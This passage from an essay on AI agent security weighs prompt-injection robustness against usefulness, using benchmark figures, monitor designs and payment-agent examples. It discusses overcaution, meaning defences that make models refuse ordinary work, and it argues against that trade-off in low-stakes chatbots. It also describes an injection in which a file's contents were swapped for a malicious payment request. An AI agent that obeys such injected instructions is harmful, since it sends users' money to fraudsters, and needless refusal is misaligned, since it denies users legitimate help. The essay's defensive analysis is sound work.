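On *AgentDyn*'s harder tasks the gap was wider. Without an attack, the undefended model completed 61.7% of tasks, RAISED 60.0% and SecAlign++ 45.6%.

Robustness can also make an agent more useful, because an agent that obeys an injection often fails to finish the user's task. If a fraction a of tasks contain an attack, the share completed is

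(1 − a) × (rate without attacks) + a × (rate under attack).

On the AgentDojo figures, SecAlign++ completes more tasks than the undefended model only if attackers target more than 40% of tasks. For RAISED, the threshold is about 6%. Most offices are likely to face attacks on far less than 6% of tasks, so for now the main reason to use either defence is to prevent harm. These results come from fixed attacks, and RAISED might lose more usefulness against an adaptive attacker.

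System designs can also be made more useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* tested an agent called Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Randori completes more runs partly because its planner may decide, before it sees any outside data, to trust a particular piece of it, such as the contents of a bill the user wants to pay. Removing this option cut completed runs from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

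The two successful attacks exploited that option. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request. Without the option, the system blocks both the attack and the genuine payment. As with the emailed travel refund, no training method can remove this conflict if the file is the only evidence. So part of the trade-off is real, but many of the losses measured so far come from methods that developers could improve.

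### A chatbot, a coding agent and an agent that pays

How much usefulness to give up depends on what an attack could achieve and whether anyone could undo the damage. An attack on a chatbot with no tools or private data can do little more than produce a bad answer, while over-refusal affects ordinary users every day. The chatbot's developer should probably reject a change like the one in Guo and colleagues' experiment, which gained 1.6 points of robustness and lost 16 points of helpfulness. More caution would make sense if users rely on the chatbot for medical or financial decisions, where a bad answer could do serious harm.

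A coding agent can do more damage, but it can't work without following instructions from files. Version control, which keeps earlier copies of a project, makes many of the agent's mistakes reversible. Anthropic's monitor therefore lets the agent edit files inside the project without checking the edits, but it checks actions such as running commands or contacting outside services. A low false-alarm rate suits this work because the agent takes many steps. Changes to systems customers are using are harder to reverse, and Anthropic still recommends that a person review the high-stakes ones.

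More caution is justified for an agent that can make payments. Suppose each false alarm takes up $5 of the clerk's time. At the monitor's rates, stopping one more dangerous action would cost about $3,900 in false alarms, which is too much to protect a scratch file but worth paying to stop an $88,000 payment to a fraudster. But this assumes the clerk keeps checking properly, and a clerk who faces 849 false alarms probably won't. A narrower rule would work better. The agent could pay known suppliers from the firm's own records and stop only when an invoice gives new bank details, which the clerk would confirm by telephone. This would delay a few genuine payments, but it wouldn't depend on whether the model followed the instructions in the email.
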